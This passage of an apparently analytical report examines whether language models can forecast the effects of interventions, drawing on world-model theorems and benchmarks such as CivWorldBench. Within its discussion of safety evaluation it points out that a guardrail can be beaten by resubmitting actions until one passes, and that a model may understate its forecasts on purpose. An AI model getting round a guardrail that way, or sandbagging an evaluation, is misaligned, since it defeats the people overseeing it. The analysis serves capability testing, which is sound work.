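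None of this stops a user who can call the Predictor without the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse and the safety of agentic scaffolds from their guarantee, and they state that it doesn't prevent people from using the Predictor as part of an agent. Scientist AI therefore addresses the fear that a forecaster will develop goals of its own, but it doesn't refute Tallinn's point about the master program. Protecting against such a program requires controlling who can use the forecaster and what they can connect it to.

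### What the program needs in order to plan well

The forecasts have to hold when the program chooses the action. Forecasts learned from ordinary text may not, and confounding, as in the apology files, is one reason. Hubinger and colleagues give an example of an inference that runs backwards in time. If we learn that someone will find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we should conclude that the treasure is already there. That reasoning is sound for an observation, but it doesn't work for a planner choosing an action, because deciding to find treasure doesn't cause it to be there.

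The program also needs good actions to choose from. Karnofsky's code goes through all possible actions, which is impractical for a task like writing a letter. Even with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10³⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 words, nearly all of them nonsense. Something has to suggest a short list, and the program can't choose an action that isn't on it.

A language model can write the list of possible actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes a policy, which predicts which action to take in a given situation, from a forward model, which predicts what an action will lead to. Text contains many examples of both, so next-word training can teach one model to do both. This makes it harder to tell whether a good plan came from the list or from the forecasts. If every action on the list is excellent, even a poor forecaster will seem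 to plan well. An evaluator could measure what the forecasts contribute by replacing them with random numbers and seeing how much worse the chosen actions become.

Accuracy on familiar actions isn't enough either. In Gwern's example, a robot arm has to learn to grip objects from a record of random movements. The record probably contains no successful grips, because gripping takes a long series of precise movements, and more records of the same kind wouldn't help much. An agent could instead try its best guess, see how close it came and try again. A forecaster would similarly have few examples of successful blackmail to learn from, because successful blackmailers rarely reveal what they did. But someone who wants to blackmail an official can't make hundreds of attempts to learn.

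Errors also build up over several steps. If each predicted step is right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, a 10-step prediction is entirely right 90% of the time, and a 100-step prediction only 37% of the time. At 90% accuracy per step, even a 10-step prediction is entirely right only 35% of the time. Replanning after each real step limits this buildup, because the program can correct its picture of the situation before it acts again, but it doesn't help when the first action is irreversible, like leaking a document.

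### The selection effect

Even unbiased forecasts can mislead a program that always takes the best-looking action. Suppose it considers 100 actions that are all worth exactly 0. The forecasts of their value are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The program picks the action with the largest error in its favour. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen action appears to be worth 0.25 and is worth nothing. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. It gets worse as the list gets longer:

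| Number of worthless actions | Average apparent value of the best-looking one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.39 |

If the values are changes in the probability of a settlement, the negotiator with 100 options expects a letter that does nothing to raise that probability by 25 percentage points.

Real actions differ in value, so a search usually achieves something. Suppose the true values of the 100 actions also follow a normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The best-looking action now appears to be worth 0.28 on average. To find what it is really worth, multiply by the share of the variation in the forecasts that comes from real differences:

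0.05² / (0.05² + 0.1²) = 0.2

That gives 0.056, which is better than the average action, worth 0, but less than half of the 0.125 that a perfect forecaster would get. The exaggeration can also lead the program to act when it should do nothing. If acting carries a penalty of 0.1, the program will still act because the apparent gain is 0.28, and it will lose 0.044 on average.

One remedy is to multiply every forecast by 0.2 before comparing it with the cost. A forecaster that reported exact Bayesian probabilities from a correct prior would in effect have made this correction already, and its best-looking action would on average be worth what it seemed. LawZero's Predictor is supposed to approximate such probabilities, so the effect would arise only to the extent that the approximation fails. To correct any other forecaster, someone has to know how large its errors are on the kind of action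 in question. Good calibration on ordinary questions doesn't show that a forecaster is calibrated on the actions that a search picks out.

Repeating the questions also helps if the errors are random. Averaging 25 independent forecasts for each action cuts the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.02, and the best of 100 worthless actions then appears to be worth only 0.05. This takes 2,500 forecasts instead of 100. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that stay the same every time. If the forecaster tends to overrate threats, for example, the program will keep choosing them. The camera example is an extreme version of this problem, because the search looks for actions that make the camera misleading.

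A guardrail has the same weakness if a program can keep submitting new actions until one passes. If the guardrail stops 98% of harmful actions and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 harmful actions gets through is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Bengio and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover this, because it excludes both agentic scaffolds and harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes.

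### Language models as the forecaster in a search

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys text world models, which take a description of a situation and a possible action, and return a description of what follows. A web agent can use one to choose what to click. It lists a few possible clicks, has a language model describe what each would do to the page, scores the descriptions against the task, and makes the click with the best score. WebDreamer, a system built by Gu and colleagues (2025), scores possible actions this way. Simulating first makes most sense for a click that the agent can't undo, such as one that places an order.

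Prediction accuracy depends heavily on the setting. Li and colleagues tested models in five text environments, and in the structured ones, including ALFWorld (household tasks) and SciWorld (simple science experiments), the models predicted the next state correctly about 99% of the time. To train the models, the researchers collected 40,000 to 70,000 records of an agent's attempts in each environment. Nobody has that many comparable records of attempts to influence a particular minister, and people don't follow fixed rules as a household simulator does.

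Web pages are harder to predict in full because they can run to thousands of tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. A click usually changes only a few elements, so some systems predict only the change. Gu and colleagues compared short descriptions of the change with full page code and other formats. The short descriptions were about as useful for scoring clicks when the agent looked a little way ahead, but their quality fell fastest as it looked further. This is some evidence that errors accumulate in practice as well as in theory. Because the study compares forecast formats, it doesn't show how much an agent gains from forecasting at all.

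An accuracy of 99% also doesn't measure how much better an agent's choices become. A model could predict nearly everything about the next page correctly but miss the one detail that determines which of two clicks is better. It could also make many mistakes that affect every option equally and still rank the options correctly. The relevant comparison is between the same agent with and without the search, on the same tasks and with the same amount of computing.

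Equal computing matters because a search uses much more of it than choosing actions directly. An agent that needs 20 clicks to finish a task calls the model 20 times if it simply chooses each click. If it considers five options and looks two steps ahead before every click, it needs 5 + 25 = 30 predictions each time and 600 in total, not counting the work of scoring them. Looking three steps ahead raises the total to 3,100. The agent can make fewer predictions by dropping unpromising options early, but it may drop the best one.

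When a program follows exact rules, a model can write code that carries out those rules and run it instead of predicting what the program will do. No such code exists for most people and organisations. Many agents don't make explicit forecasts. Li and colleagues describe them as largely reactive because they go straight from what they observe to the next action.

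## Can an AI agent plan well without stating good forecasts?

An AI agent might have implicit planning competence (skill at choosing actions that work, whether or not it can state what they will cause) and still fail a forecasting test. Similarly, a chess player may see the right move at once but be unable to say how often it wins. There is a mathematical argument that the choices of any agent that handles enough long tasks must contain the information needed for good forecasts. Experiments suggest that the forecasts language models state are often much worse than such information would allow.

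### The world-model theorem

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study an environment that works like a board game with dice and has a finite number of states. At each step the agent sees the current state and picks an action, and chance determines the next state. The probabilities depend only on the current state and the action, and they never change. The agent can eventually get from any state to any other.

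A world model of this environment is a list of estimates of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Each estimate is a one-step forecast conditional on an action. Since the state includes everything that affects what happens next, there are no hidden confounders, and the same probability applies if someone sets the action from outside.

The agent's goals are states to reach, either in the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these sub-goals, and the number of sub-goals is its depth, n. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

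In this setting, a general agent's success rate on every goal up to depth n is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. δ is the agent's maximum failure rate, a form of regret. If the best possible robot would deal with the fault 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, a general agent has to deal with it at least 72% of the time. The definition places no conditions on the agent's forecasts, beliefs or training.

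The theorem is that anyone who can watch what such an agent chooses when given different goals can work out the transition probabilities to within a known error.

### How choices reveal a probability

Suppose a robot has a button that opens a door 35% of the time. An outsider who doesn't know this figure tells the robot to press the button 20 times and lets it choose between two goals. The robot succeeds at the first goal if the door opens at most k times, and at the second if it opens more than k times. It has to commit to one of them with its first action, for instance by turning left or right. The outsider repeats the offer with different values of k:

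| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 75% | More than 5 |
| 6 | 42% | 58% | More than 6 |
| 7 | 60% | 40% | At most 7 |
| 8 | 76% | 24% | At most 8 |

The best possible robot switches from "more than" to "at most" when k reaches 7. From that switch, the outsider can infer that the button works between about 33% and 38% of the time, without asking the robot for a probability. With 200 presses instead of 20, the range would be only about half a percentage point wide.

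A less competent robot gives a less precise answer. If δ is 0.5, it only has to succeed half as often as the best possible robot, so it can pick either goal when k is 6 or 7. It still has to choose correctly when k is 5 or 8. When k is 5, for example, picking "at most 5" would give it a 25% chance of success, which is less than half of the 75% available.

For a deterministic agent, which always makes the same choice in the same situation, Richens and colleagues prove this limit on the error of the estimate P̂:

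|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a true probability of 35%, the largest possible error in percentage points is:

| Goal depth n | δ = 0 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 21 | 24 | 67 |
| 101 | 7 | 8 | 21 |
| 1,001 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

The bottom right figure is surprising. Even if an agent succeeds at goals with 1,001 parts only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, its choices must determine the probability to within 7 percentage points. For nearly perfect agents, the error shrinks faster than the formula suggests, roughly in proportion to 1/n, as in the door example.

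The limit is weak for rare events. With a depth of 101 and δ = 0, it allows an error of 1.4 percentage points on an outcome with a 1% chance. An agent could therefore be very good at long tasks and still treat a rare disaster as impossible.

The theorem also doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. To pick the better of two buttons for a single press, the robot only has to know which one works more often, not how often each one works. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices need not reveal anything about the size of any transition probability, even if every choice is optimal.

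They also tested the idea on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities with low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the procedure to work, at least in an environment this small.

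### Randomness and hidden information

The original proof assumes the agent never randomises and always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

An observer can infer less from an agent's choices when they are random. A robot that tosses a coin between "at most k" and "more than k" always succeeds at least half as often as the best possible robot, but an observer learns nothing about the door from its choices. The extension therefore requires δ to be below 0.5. Cifuentes illustrates it with the 35% chance and 20 trials used above and a δ of 0.2. The agent may then favor either option when k is 6 or 7, and an observer could estimate the chance as 25%, 30% or 35%, depending on which options it favors.

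He also shows that much simpler goals are enough. Suppose the robot can choose between making the door open once and making it stay shut several times in a row. The chance of one opening is 35%, compared with 0.65² = 42% for two failures in a row and 0.65³ = 27% for three. A good robot therefore prefers two failures to one opening, and one opening to three failures. From those two choices, an observer can work out that the button works between 32% and 38% of the time.

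The result for hidden information doesn't prove that someone who negotiates well has an accurate model of what the other side privately wants. Its goals still refer to the true state of the world, so a robot that can't see the door can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. It can even be the best possible robot while moving at random after its first choice, because nothing in the setting rewards speed. A negotiator only sees what the other side writes and does, and Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to what the agent observes, a perfect agent might not need to know the underlying probabilities at all.

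### What the theorem doesn't show

The theorem doesn't show that an agent can report what its choices imply. Richens and colleagues say it shows that the agent's policy (the rule that turns situations and goals into actions) contains a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. They also draw no conclusions about what the agent knows in any deeper sense. The robot might choose correctly in all the door gambles and still answer "90%" when someone asks how often the button works.

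The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that is competent at only a few tasks. To recover one probability, the proof needs the agent to do well on n specific either-or goals, like the ones about the door, though not on every conceivable goal. An agent that has learned to write one effective kind of threatening letter hasn't shown that it can choose between "at most 6" and "more than 6" of 20 officials giving in, so the theorem doesn't establish that it has any estimate of how often officials give in.

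People also differ from the environment in the proof because they remember earlier attempts and their reactions change. So the theorem makes it more plausible that a highly capable general agent has the information needed for action-conditional forecasts, but it can't show that a particular language model has that information about a particular group of people.

### Forecasts of success on coding tasks

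The simplest forecast to check about a model's own actions is whether it will complete a task if it tries. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, asked 15 models for this forecast before giving them short Python tasks to attempt. Five models came from each of the Llama, GPT and Claude families. The researchers turned off the models' hidden reasoning, because a model that could reason first might solve the task before giving its forecast.

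The full paper, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), reports that every model overestimated its success rate on the 1,140 tasks, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from the ones they couldn't.

An example shows how these two findings fit together. Suppose a model can do half the jobs it is offered, and earns 1 for each success and loses 1 for each failure. If it trusts its own forecasts, it should accept a job whenever it thinks its chance of success is above 50%. A model with perfect foresight would accept only the half it can do and earn 0.5 per job offered. GPT-4.1 was so overconfident that under this rule it would accept every job, fail at half of them, and make no profit on average. If it instead accepted only the jobs to which it gave more than a 97% chance of success, the same forecasts would earn it about 0.1 per job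 offered.

GPT-4.1's forecasts therefore contained some information about which jobs were harder, although they were far too high. Someone with a record of its past performance could have found the 97% threshold and used the forecasts profitably. An evaluator who looked only at the Brier score would have underestimated how useful the forecasts were.

Barkan and colleagues expected newer models to be better at this because developers train them to work as agents, but their first results showed almost no such trend. The later paper did find that newer Claude models were less overconfident and better at distinguishing the tasks, though most Claude models still distinguished them less well than several Llama and GPT models. The first study included GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, both from the first half of 2025, so the exact figures may not hold for current models. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic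 Overconfidence* (2026) also found systematic overconfidence on longer, multi-step tasks that involve tools.

### Forecasts at every step

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tried to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make better forecasts. The model worked on household tasks in ALFWorld, text adventure games in TextWorld and online shopping in WebShop. With each action, it gave the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. The training rewarded forecasts that had a low Brier score when compared with the attempt's final result.

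The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen step from a successful attempt gets a higher forecast than one from a failed attempt. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On recorded attempts, the training raised it from near chance in all three environments:

| Environment | Before training | After training | Step number and output length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 |
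| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 |

The last column comes from a simple statistical predictor that doesn't use the model's forecast. It does well partly because long attempts are usually failing, and it beats the trained model in two of the three environments. After a correction for step number and output length, the trained forecasts still scored between 0.626 and 0.811, while the untrained ones were close to chance. So some of the improvement was real, but it was smaller than in the headline figures.

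Hathidara then trained the agent while it acted in ALFWorld, using four versions of the reward. The Brier score over all steps fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, so always forecasting 5.7% would score about 0.054. The AUROC over the first three steps is a fairer measure, and it rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790.

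The agent mostly got better at recognising which tasks were too hard for it. Among attempts at the same task, its forecasts in the first three steps didn't reliably get better at separating successes from failures, except in TextWorld, where the improvement disappeared over the full attempt. The difference matters for a test of strategic danger because a planner has to compare actions within one situation. For example, an agent that knows a minister is hard to influence may still not know whether to flatter or threaten her.

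The training also left the agent's success rate in ALFWorld almost unchanged. It completed 20.1% of the tasks before training and between 18.9% and 20.3% afterwards. An evaluator who relied on stated forecasts would have wrongly concluded that the agent had become much more capable at these tasks. In TextWorld, however, its success rate rose from 14.6% to 26.2%. A larger model with 14 billion parameters showed a smaller gain in AUROC, and the study didn't include any model near the frontier.

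### Accurate warnings that make things worse

Good predictions of failure also don't always help. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small separate model, called a critic, to monitor an agent and predict whether it would fail. The critic reached an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out tasks. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's input.

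On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, these interventions lowered the success rate of an agent based on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to between 35% and 39%. An agent based on GLM-4.7 lost between 0 and 4 points. The reason is that an interruption can rescue a failing attempt but can also ruin one that was going well. The change in the success rate is

p × r − (1 − p) × d

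where p is the share of tasks the agent fails without help, r is the share of those that the interventions rescue, and d is the share of the other tasks that they ruin. In a pilot on ALFWorld with an agent based on Qwen-3-8B, p was about 89%, r was 12% and d was 56%. The interventions therefore rescued about 10.7% of all tasks and ruined about 6%, a net gain of 4.7 points. If the agent had failed only half the time, the same r and d would have produced a loss of 22 points.

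Better predictions wouldn't have made much difference. Vasudev and colleagues estimated that success would rise by 4 to 8 points if the system intervened only on HotPotQA attempts that were going to fail. Running each task twice and always keeping the better attempt would add 7 to 11 points.

The experiment shows that a high score for predicting failure is poor evidence that an agent, or the system around it, can avoid that failure. It doesn't show what an agent would do with its own forecasts, because the critic was a separate model. It also doesn't count against the view that planners need a forecast for each of their options, because the critic forecast only what would happen if the agent carried on.

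### Training an agent to act and forecast together

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents*, trained a single model on both skills. Their method, CoPE, takes the agent's successful attempts and trains the model to predict, from each point in an attempt, the action it took next and the two after that. They compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent only for the final result. The success rates, in per cent, were:

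| Benchmark | Ordinary training | CoPE |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 90.5 | 95.5 |
| ScienceWorld (science experiments) | 64.5 | 72.5 |
| WebShop | 64.5 | 77.0 |
| AppWorld (using phone apps), normal tasks | 41.7 | 55.4 |
| AppWorld, harder tasks | 18.7 | 22.5 |
| τ²-bench (customer service), retail | 17.5 | 29.4 |
| τ²-bench, airline | 26.2 | 16.2 |

CoPE trains the model to predict its own actions, not their consequences, and it doesn't produce probabilities for events in the world. ECHO, an earlier method, trains the agent to predict what it will observe next. It also beat ordinary training on the three benchmarks where the researchers tried it, but by less than CoPE did.

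In another experiment, Yu and colleagues trained a separate forecaster and used it to help agents choose among eight possible actions in ScienceWorld. The forecaster raised the success rate from 62.5% to 70% for an agent partway through ordinary training. It made no real difference to the CoPE agent, which doesn't write forecasts when it acts. That agent scored 73.5% without the forecaster and 73% with it. The researchers conclude that its choices already reflected what the forecasts could offer.

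The drop on the airline tasks came from confounding, as in the apology files. In 38% of those tasks, the agent should leave the airline's records unchanged, for example by refusing a refund. Early in training, it succeeded at 52% of these tasks, compared with 8.9% of the tasks that required a change. Most of its successes were therefore refusals, and because it learned only from successes, it learned to refuse customers it should have helped.

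### Measuring both forecasts and choices

An agent can have a better Brier score than another and still make a worse choice. In the office example, where an apology raises the chance of settlement from 50% to 55%, suppose one agent forecasts 95% with an apology and 90% without, and another forecasts 52% with and 53% without. The first agent apologises, which is the better choice, but its expected Brier score is about 0.41. The second doesn't apologise and has an expected score of about 0.25, which is much better because lower Brier scores mean more accurate forecasts.

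A poor stated forecast is therefore weak evidence that a model can't plan. The model may be overconfident, as GPT-4.1 was, it may never have learned to express in numbers the knowledge its choices reflect, or it may be giving a poor forecast deliberately. To tell whether a model has planning skill that its forecasts don't show, an evaluator has to put it in the same situations twice, once to ask for a forecast for each option and once to let it choose and see what happens.

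The either-or goals in the theorem turn an agent's choices into probabilities, which can be compared directly with the probabilities it states. Richens and colleagues note that if an agent acts consistently on mistaken beliefs, the same procedure recovers those beliefs. An evaluator could then check whether the implied probabilities are more accurate than the stated ones. This takes many trials under fixed conditions, so it is possible in a simulation but not with a real official.

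A model that forecasts well but chooses badly isn't safe either, because a user or a search program can choose for it. A low score on forecasting or choosing is reassuring only if the other score is also low.

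## Do models that forecast events well also forecast the effects of interventions?

The evidence so far suggests that the models at the top of forecasting leaderboards are not also the best at forecasting the effects of interventions, so evaluators can't rely on those leaderboards and skip the harder tests. More capable models tend to do somewhat better at both tasks, but models that differ a lot in how well they forecast events can differ only a little in how well they forecast what a change would do.

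The most direct comparison comes from *CivWorldBench*, which tests the same models on forecasting both events and the effects of interventions in the same Freeciv worlds. It includes eleven interventions, compared with two in an earlier Freeciv pilot by Lee and colleagues.

### Three levels of question

The benchmark contains 475 worlds and 1,900 decision points, the moments at which a model has to answer. At each one, the model reads three reports on the state of the world, usually 40 turns apart, and a summary of what happened in between. The questions come at three levels:

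- Events. How large will each civilisation's treasury, army or population be later in the game? How likely is it that someone captures a city or forms an alliance? These are passive forecasts.
- Hidden states. Which civilisations are the most aggressive, or the keenest on expansion, trade or building? How often do disasters strike in this world?
- Interventions. What will happen if the researchers change something in the saved game? They might add gold to a treasury, destroy cities, grant a technology, make a civilisation more aggressive or change its attitude to a neighbour.

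Like Lee and colleagues, the researchers find out what an edit does by running several copies, or branches, of a saved game. They run a control branch with no edit twice to check that the result repeats. Another branch gets the real edit, and a third gets a placebo edit, which resembles the real one but should do little or nothing of interest. For example, the real edit to a personality trait adds 90 points on a scale from 10 to 150, and the placebo adds 3.

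The model forecasts the same quantities with and without the edit, and the difference between its two answers is its predicted effect. Three measures then compare this with the branches. Direction is how often the model correctly predicts whether a quantity will go up or down. Capture also takes the size of the effect into account:

capture = 1 − (sum of the errors in the predicted effects) / (sum of the sizes of the actual effects)

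Suppose the researchers make one civilisation more expansionist in each of three worlds, and a model predicts how many cities it will gain as a result:

| World | Actual change in cities | Predicted change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +4 | +7 | 3 |
| Second | +1 | +3 | 2 |
| Third | −1 | +2 | 3 |

The errors add up to 8 and the actual changes to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so capture is 1 − 8/6 = −0.33. A model that predicted no change from the edit in any world would have errors of 4, 1 and 1, and a capture of 0. The model in the table does worse than this, even though it gets the direction right in two of the three worlds.

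The third measure, specificity, is based on how much more a model's forecasts change after real edits than after placebo edits. In the example, the predicted changes have an average size of 4 cities. If the placebo edits moved the same forecasts by 3.5 cities on average, specificity would be 1 − 3.5/4 = 0.125. A model whose forecasts changed only after real edits would score 1.

### What the models got right and wrong

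The researchers tested eleven models. These are the results for six of them when they could see the whole map:

| Model | Passive skill | Direction correct | Capture | Shift after real edit | Shift after placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | 63% | −0.25 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.34 | 61% | −0.35 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 69% | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 64% | −0.60 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
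| Gemma 4 31B | 0.21 | 64% | −0.61 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.03 | 59% | −0.65 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

Passive skill here is the percentage by which a model's error in predicting quantities is lower than that of a simple trend forecast. The direction figures exclude missing answers and predictions of no change. In the official direction scores, which count missing answers as wrong, ten of the eleven models score above 50%. The exception, Nemotron 3 Ultra, gave unreadable answers to at least a third of the intervention questions.

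The models differ far more in how well they forecast events than in how often they predict the direction of an intervention's effect. GLM-5.3's event forecasts have 37% less error than the trend forecast and gpt-oss-120b's only 3% less, but their accuracy on direction differs by 4 percentage points. Accuracy on direction has little room to improve because the branches of a game also diverge by chance. The researchers estimate that even perfect knowledge of the effects would give the right direction only about 71% of the time.

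Models do much worse on capture. Nine of the eleven scored below −0.3, and none reached 0 in this setting. Chance can't explain the negative scores, since a model can always get 0 by predicting no effect. The researchers estimate that perfect knowledge would score about 0.39. Even when models got the direction right, 17% to 35% of their predictions were more than twice the actual effect, which is less accurate than predicting no effect.

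Placebo edits moved the forecasts about as much as real ones did. The researchers conclude that the models overreact to being told about a change, but some of the movement may be noise. A model usually answers the edited and unedited questions in separate prompts, and most of the models ran with random sampling, so their answers would vary a little even if the question stayed the same. Asking the unedited question twice would show how much of the shift is a reaction to the edit.

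Capture also favors models that change their forecasts little in response to edits. Opus 5 had the best score and the smallest shifts, and a model that ignored every edit would have scored even better. Across the eleven models, passive skill and capture correlate at about 0.7, but some of that correlation could come from better forecasters giving steadier answers, without knowing more about what the edits do.

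Models do better on the most direct effects. For the quantity that an edit changes immediately, such as the treasury after a gift of gold, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next got the direction of change right 75% to 78% of the time. Indirect effects, which a strategist would care about most, are harder to forecast because they depend on how the civilisations react.

A model may also have the ability despite a low score. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol a manual for the game, a programming tool and a way to keep notes, so that it could coordinate its answers with and without the edit. Its capture rose from −0.60 to 0.13 and its specificity from about 0 to 0.86, although it saw the same reports on each world. A dangerous-capability test that gave models only a prompt could miss an improvement of this size.

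### Does a better forecaster give better advice?

In a second experiment, four models advised an agent that was playing the game. The agent, Flash-Next, wrote a plan and could revise it once, either after reviewing it alone or after reading an adviser's forecasts and suggestions. The researchers then played each final plan four times for 20 turns, in 36 worlds. The table shows how much each adviser changed the agent's game score compared with reviewing the plan alone. The two middle columns give the advisers' combined scores on two levels of the benchmark, as a percentage of the estimated best possible score:

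| Adviser | Events | Interventions | Change in game score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 36.6% | 26.7% | −0.66 | −2.70 to 1.33 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.5% | 37.7% | +1.28 | −0.47 to 3.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.7% | 19.0% | +1.40 | −0.26 to 3.00 |
| Flash-Next | 24.1% | 19.7% | +0.19 | −1.38 to 1.69 |

Kimi K3 was the best of the four advisers at forecasting events, but its advice lowered the agent's score on average, while advice from Opus 5 and Sol raised it. The intervals for all four advisers' effects include zero, so the data don't establish that any adviser helped or hurt. The difference between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is clearer. Scores were 1.94 points higher with Opus 5's advice, with an interval from 0.55 to 3.54, but the researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons. In a longer experiment in 76 worlds, Kimi K3's advice raised the average score by 3.3 points, with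 a standard error of 5.9.

The results also don't show that skill at forecasting interventions makes an adviser useful, since Kimi K3 scored higher than Sol at that level too. The advisers' results more closely match their scores on the hidden-state questions, which were 26% for Sol, 20% for Opus 5, 12% for Flash-Next and 3% for Kimi K3. With only four advisers, this could easily be a coincidence.

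In one case, Opus 5 gave helpful advice even though its forecast was poor. An agent with nine cities was threatened by a neighbour and had decided to give up two of them because it thought their loss was certain. Opus 5 pointed out that the agent had misread a number. The cities would certainly fall if attacked, but the neighbour might not attack. The agent moved and bought defenders, and ended with 3.75 cities on average instead of 1.75. Opus 5 had forecast a score of 155 for the original plan, with a range of 132 to 174, but that plan scored between 83 and 111.

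Sol's advice backfired in another game. Sol estimated only a 7% chance of losing a city but still recommended higher taxes and more defences. The agent followed this advice and went further than Sol had suggested. No city fell in any version of the game, and the agent lost 8 points because the precautions slowed its research. The researchers picked both cases afterwards as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often either outcome occurs.

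The researchers also tried something close to the search program described earlier. Each adviser forecast the results of all six final plans for a world, and the researchers checked what would have happened if the agent had always used the plan with the best forecast. None of the four advisers' forecasts produced a gain distinguishable from zero. Choosing plans by trial runs in the game worked better, and with that method, having the advisers' plans to choose from added 2.36 points. The advisers could suggest good plans, but their forecasts weren't accurate enough to pick them out reliably.

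Neither experiment tests whether a model can forecast the effects of its own actions. In the main benchmark, the evaluator makes the edits, including some that no player could make, such as changing a rival's personality. In the advice experiment, the adviser forecasts what another model's plan will achieve. The other civilisations in Freeciv also follow fixed rules. Each declares war when a number representing its attitude falls below a threshold, whereas a government might work out what its rival is trying to do and change its own behaviour in response.

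### The composite score and forecasting leaderboards

The researchers also combine all three levels into a composite score. It correlates at 0.79 to 0.95 with models' scores on ForecastBench, Metaculus's FutureEval and a third leaderboard, Prophet Arena. At first, this seems to contradict the finding that models good at passive forecasting aren't necessarily good at forecasting interventions.

Both can be true because the leaderboard comparisons include very different models. The five on FutureEval were:

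| Model | Composite score | FutureEval score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.5 | 15.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.7 | 12.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 21.9 | 12.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | −1.0 | 5.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −3.9 | −0.3 |

The correlation of 0.95 comes largely from the gap between the top three models and the bottom two. Weak models are bad at nearly everything, so almost any sensible test would separate them from strong ones. A danger test would mostly have to compare strong models, and among these, Sol and Kimi K3 have the same FutureEval score although they differed as advisers. The composite is also an average, so good passive forecasts can offset poor intervention forecasts.

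Each comparison covers only four to six models. In most of them, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of capability, correlates with the leaderboard at least as strongly as the composite does. In the three comparisons with four or more models in common, the index's correlations were 0.96 to 0.99, compared with 0.86 to 0.95 for the composite. The composite may therefore mostly reflect a model's general capability.

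Leaderboard scores can also mislead about passive forecasting skill itself. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, compared 28 models in Freeciv worlds. More capable models answered yes-or-no questions better. They also forecast quantities, such as the size of a treasury, better over short periods, but they did worse over long ones. They extrapolated fast growth, so their highest estimates were far too high when it stopped.

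Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in real data on measles in the United States from 1928 to 1962. Yes-or-no scoring hides the problem because it penalizes a forecast that is wrong by a factor of 100 no more than one that barely misses. But the scoring can't fully explain the gap in *CivWorldBench*, because the answers to its passive questions are also amounts.

### Drug trials and new interventions

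Drug trials are real interventions with public results. In *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, Koyun (2026) collected 9,996 comparisons between treated patients and a control group from 7,207 trials, then had models predict the difference between the groups twice, once with full information and once without anything that identified the treatment. If a model does just as well without knowing the treatment, its accuracy comes from other information, such as how patients with that disease usually fare.

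The table shows the results for 878 comparisons from recent trials. The first two columns of figures give the share of a simple baseline's squared error that each model removed. The last, which Koyun calls interventional skill, is the share of the remaining error that disappears when the model learns what the treatment was:

| Model | Treatment hidden | Treatment shown | Interventional skill |
|---|---|---|---|
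| Statistical model trained on earlier trials | 30% | 21% | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36% | 40% | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 35% | 0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 57% | 0.20 |

Sonnet 5, for example, had 53.8% of the error left without knowing the treatment and 43.0% with it, so knowing the treatment removed 20% of the remaining error (1 − 43.0/53.8 = 0.20). Most of its accuracy didn't depend on knowing which drug the patients took. The statistical model also seemed fairly accurate, but it did better when it didn't know the treatment. Similarly, ignoring the effect of an apology barely worsened the forecaster's Brier score.

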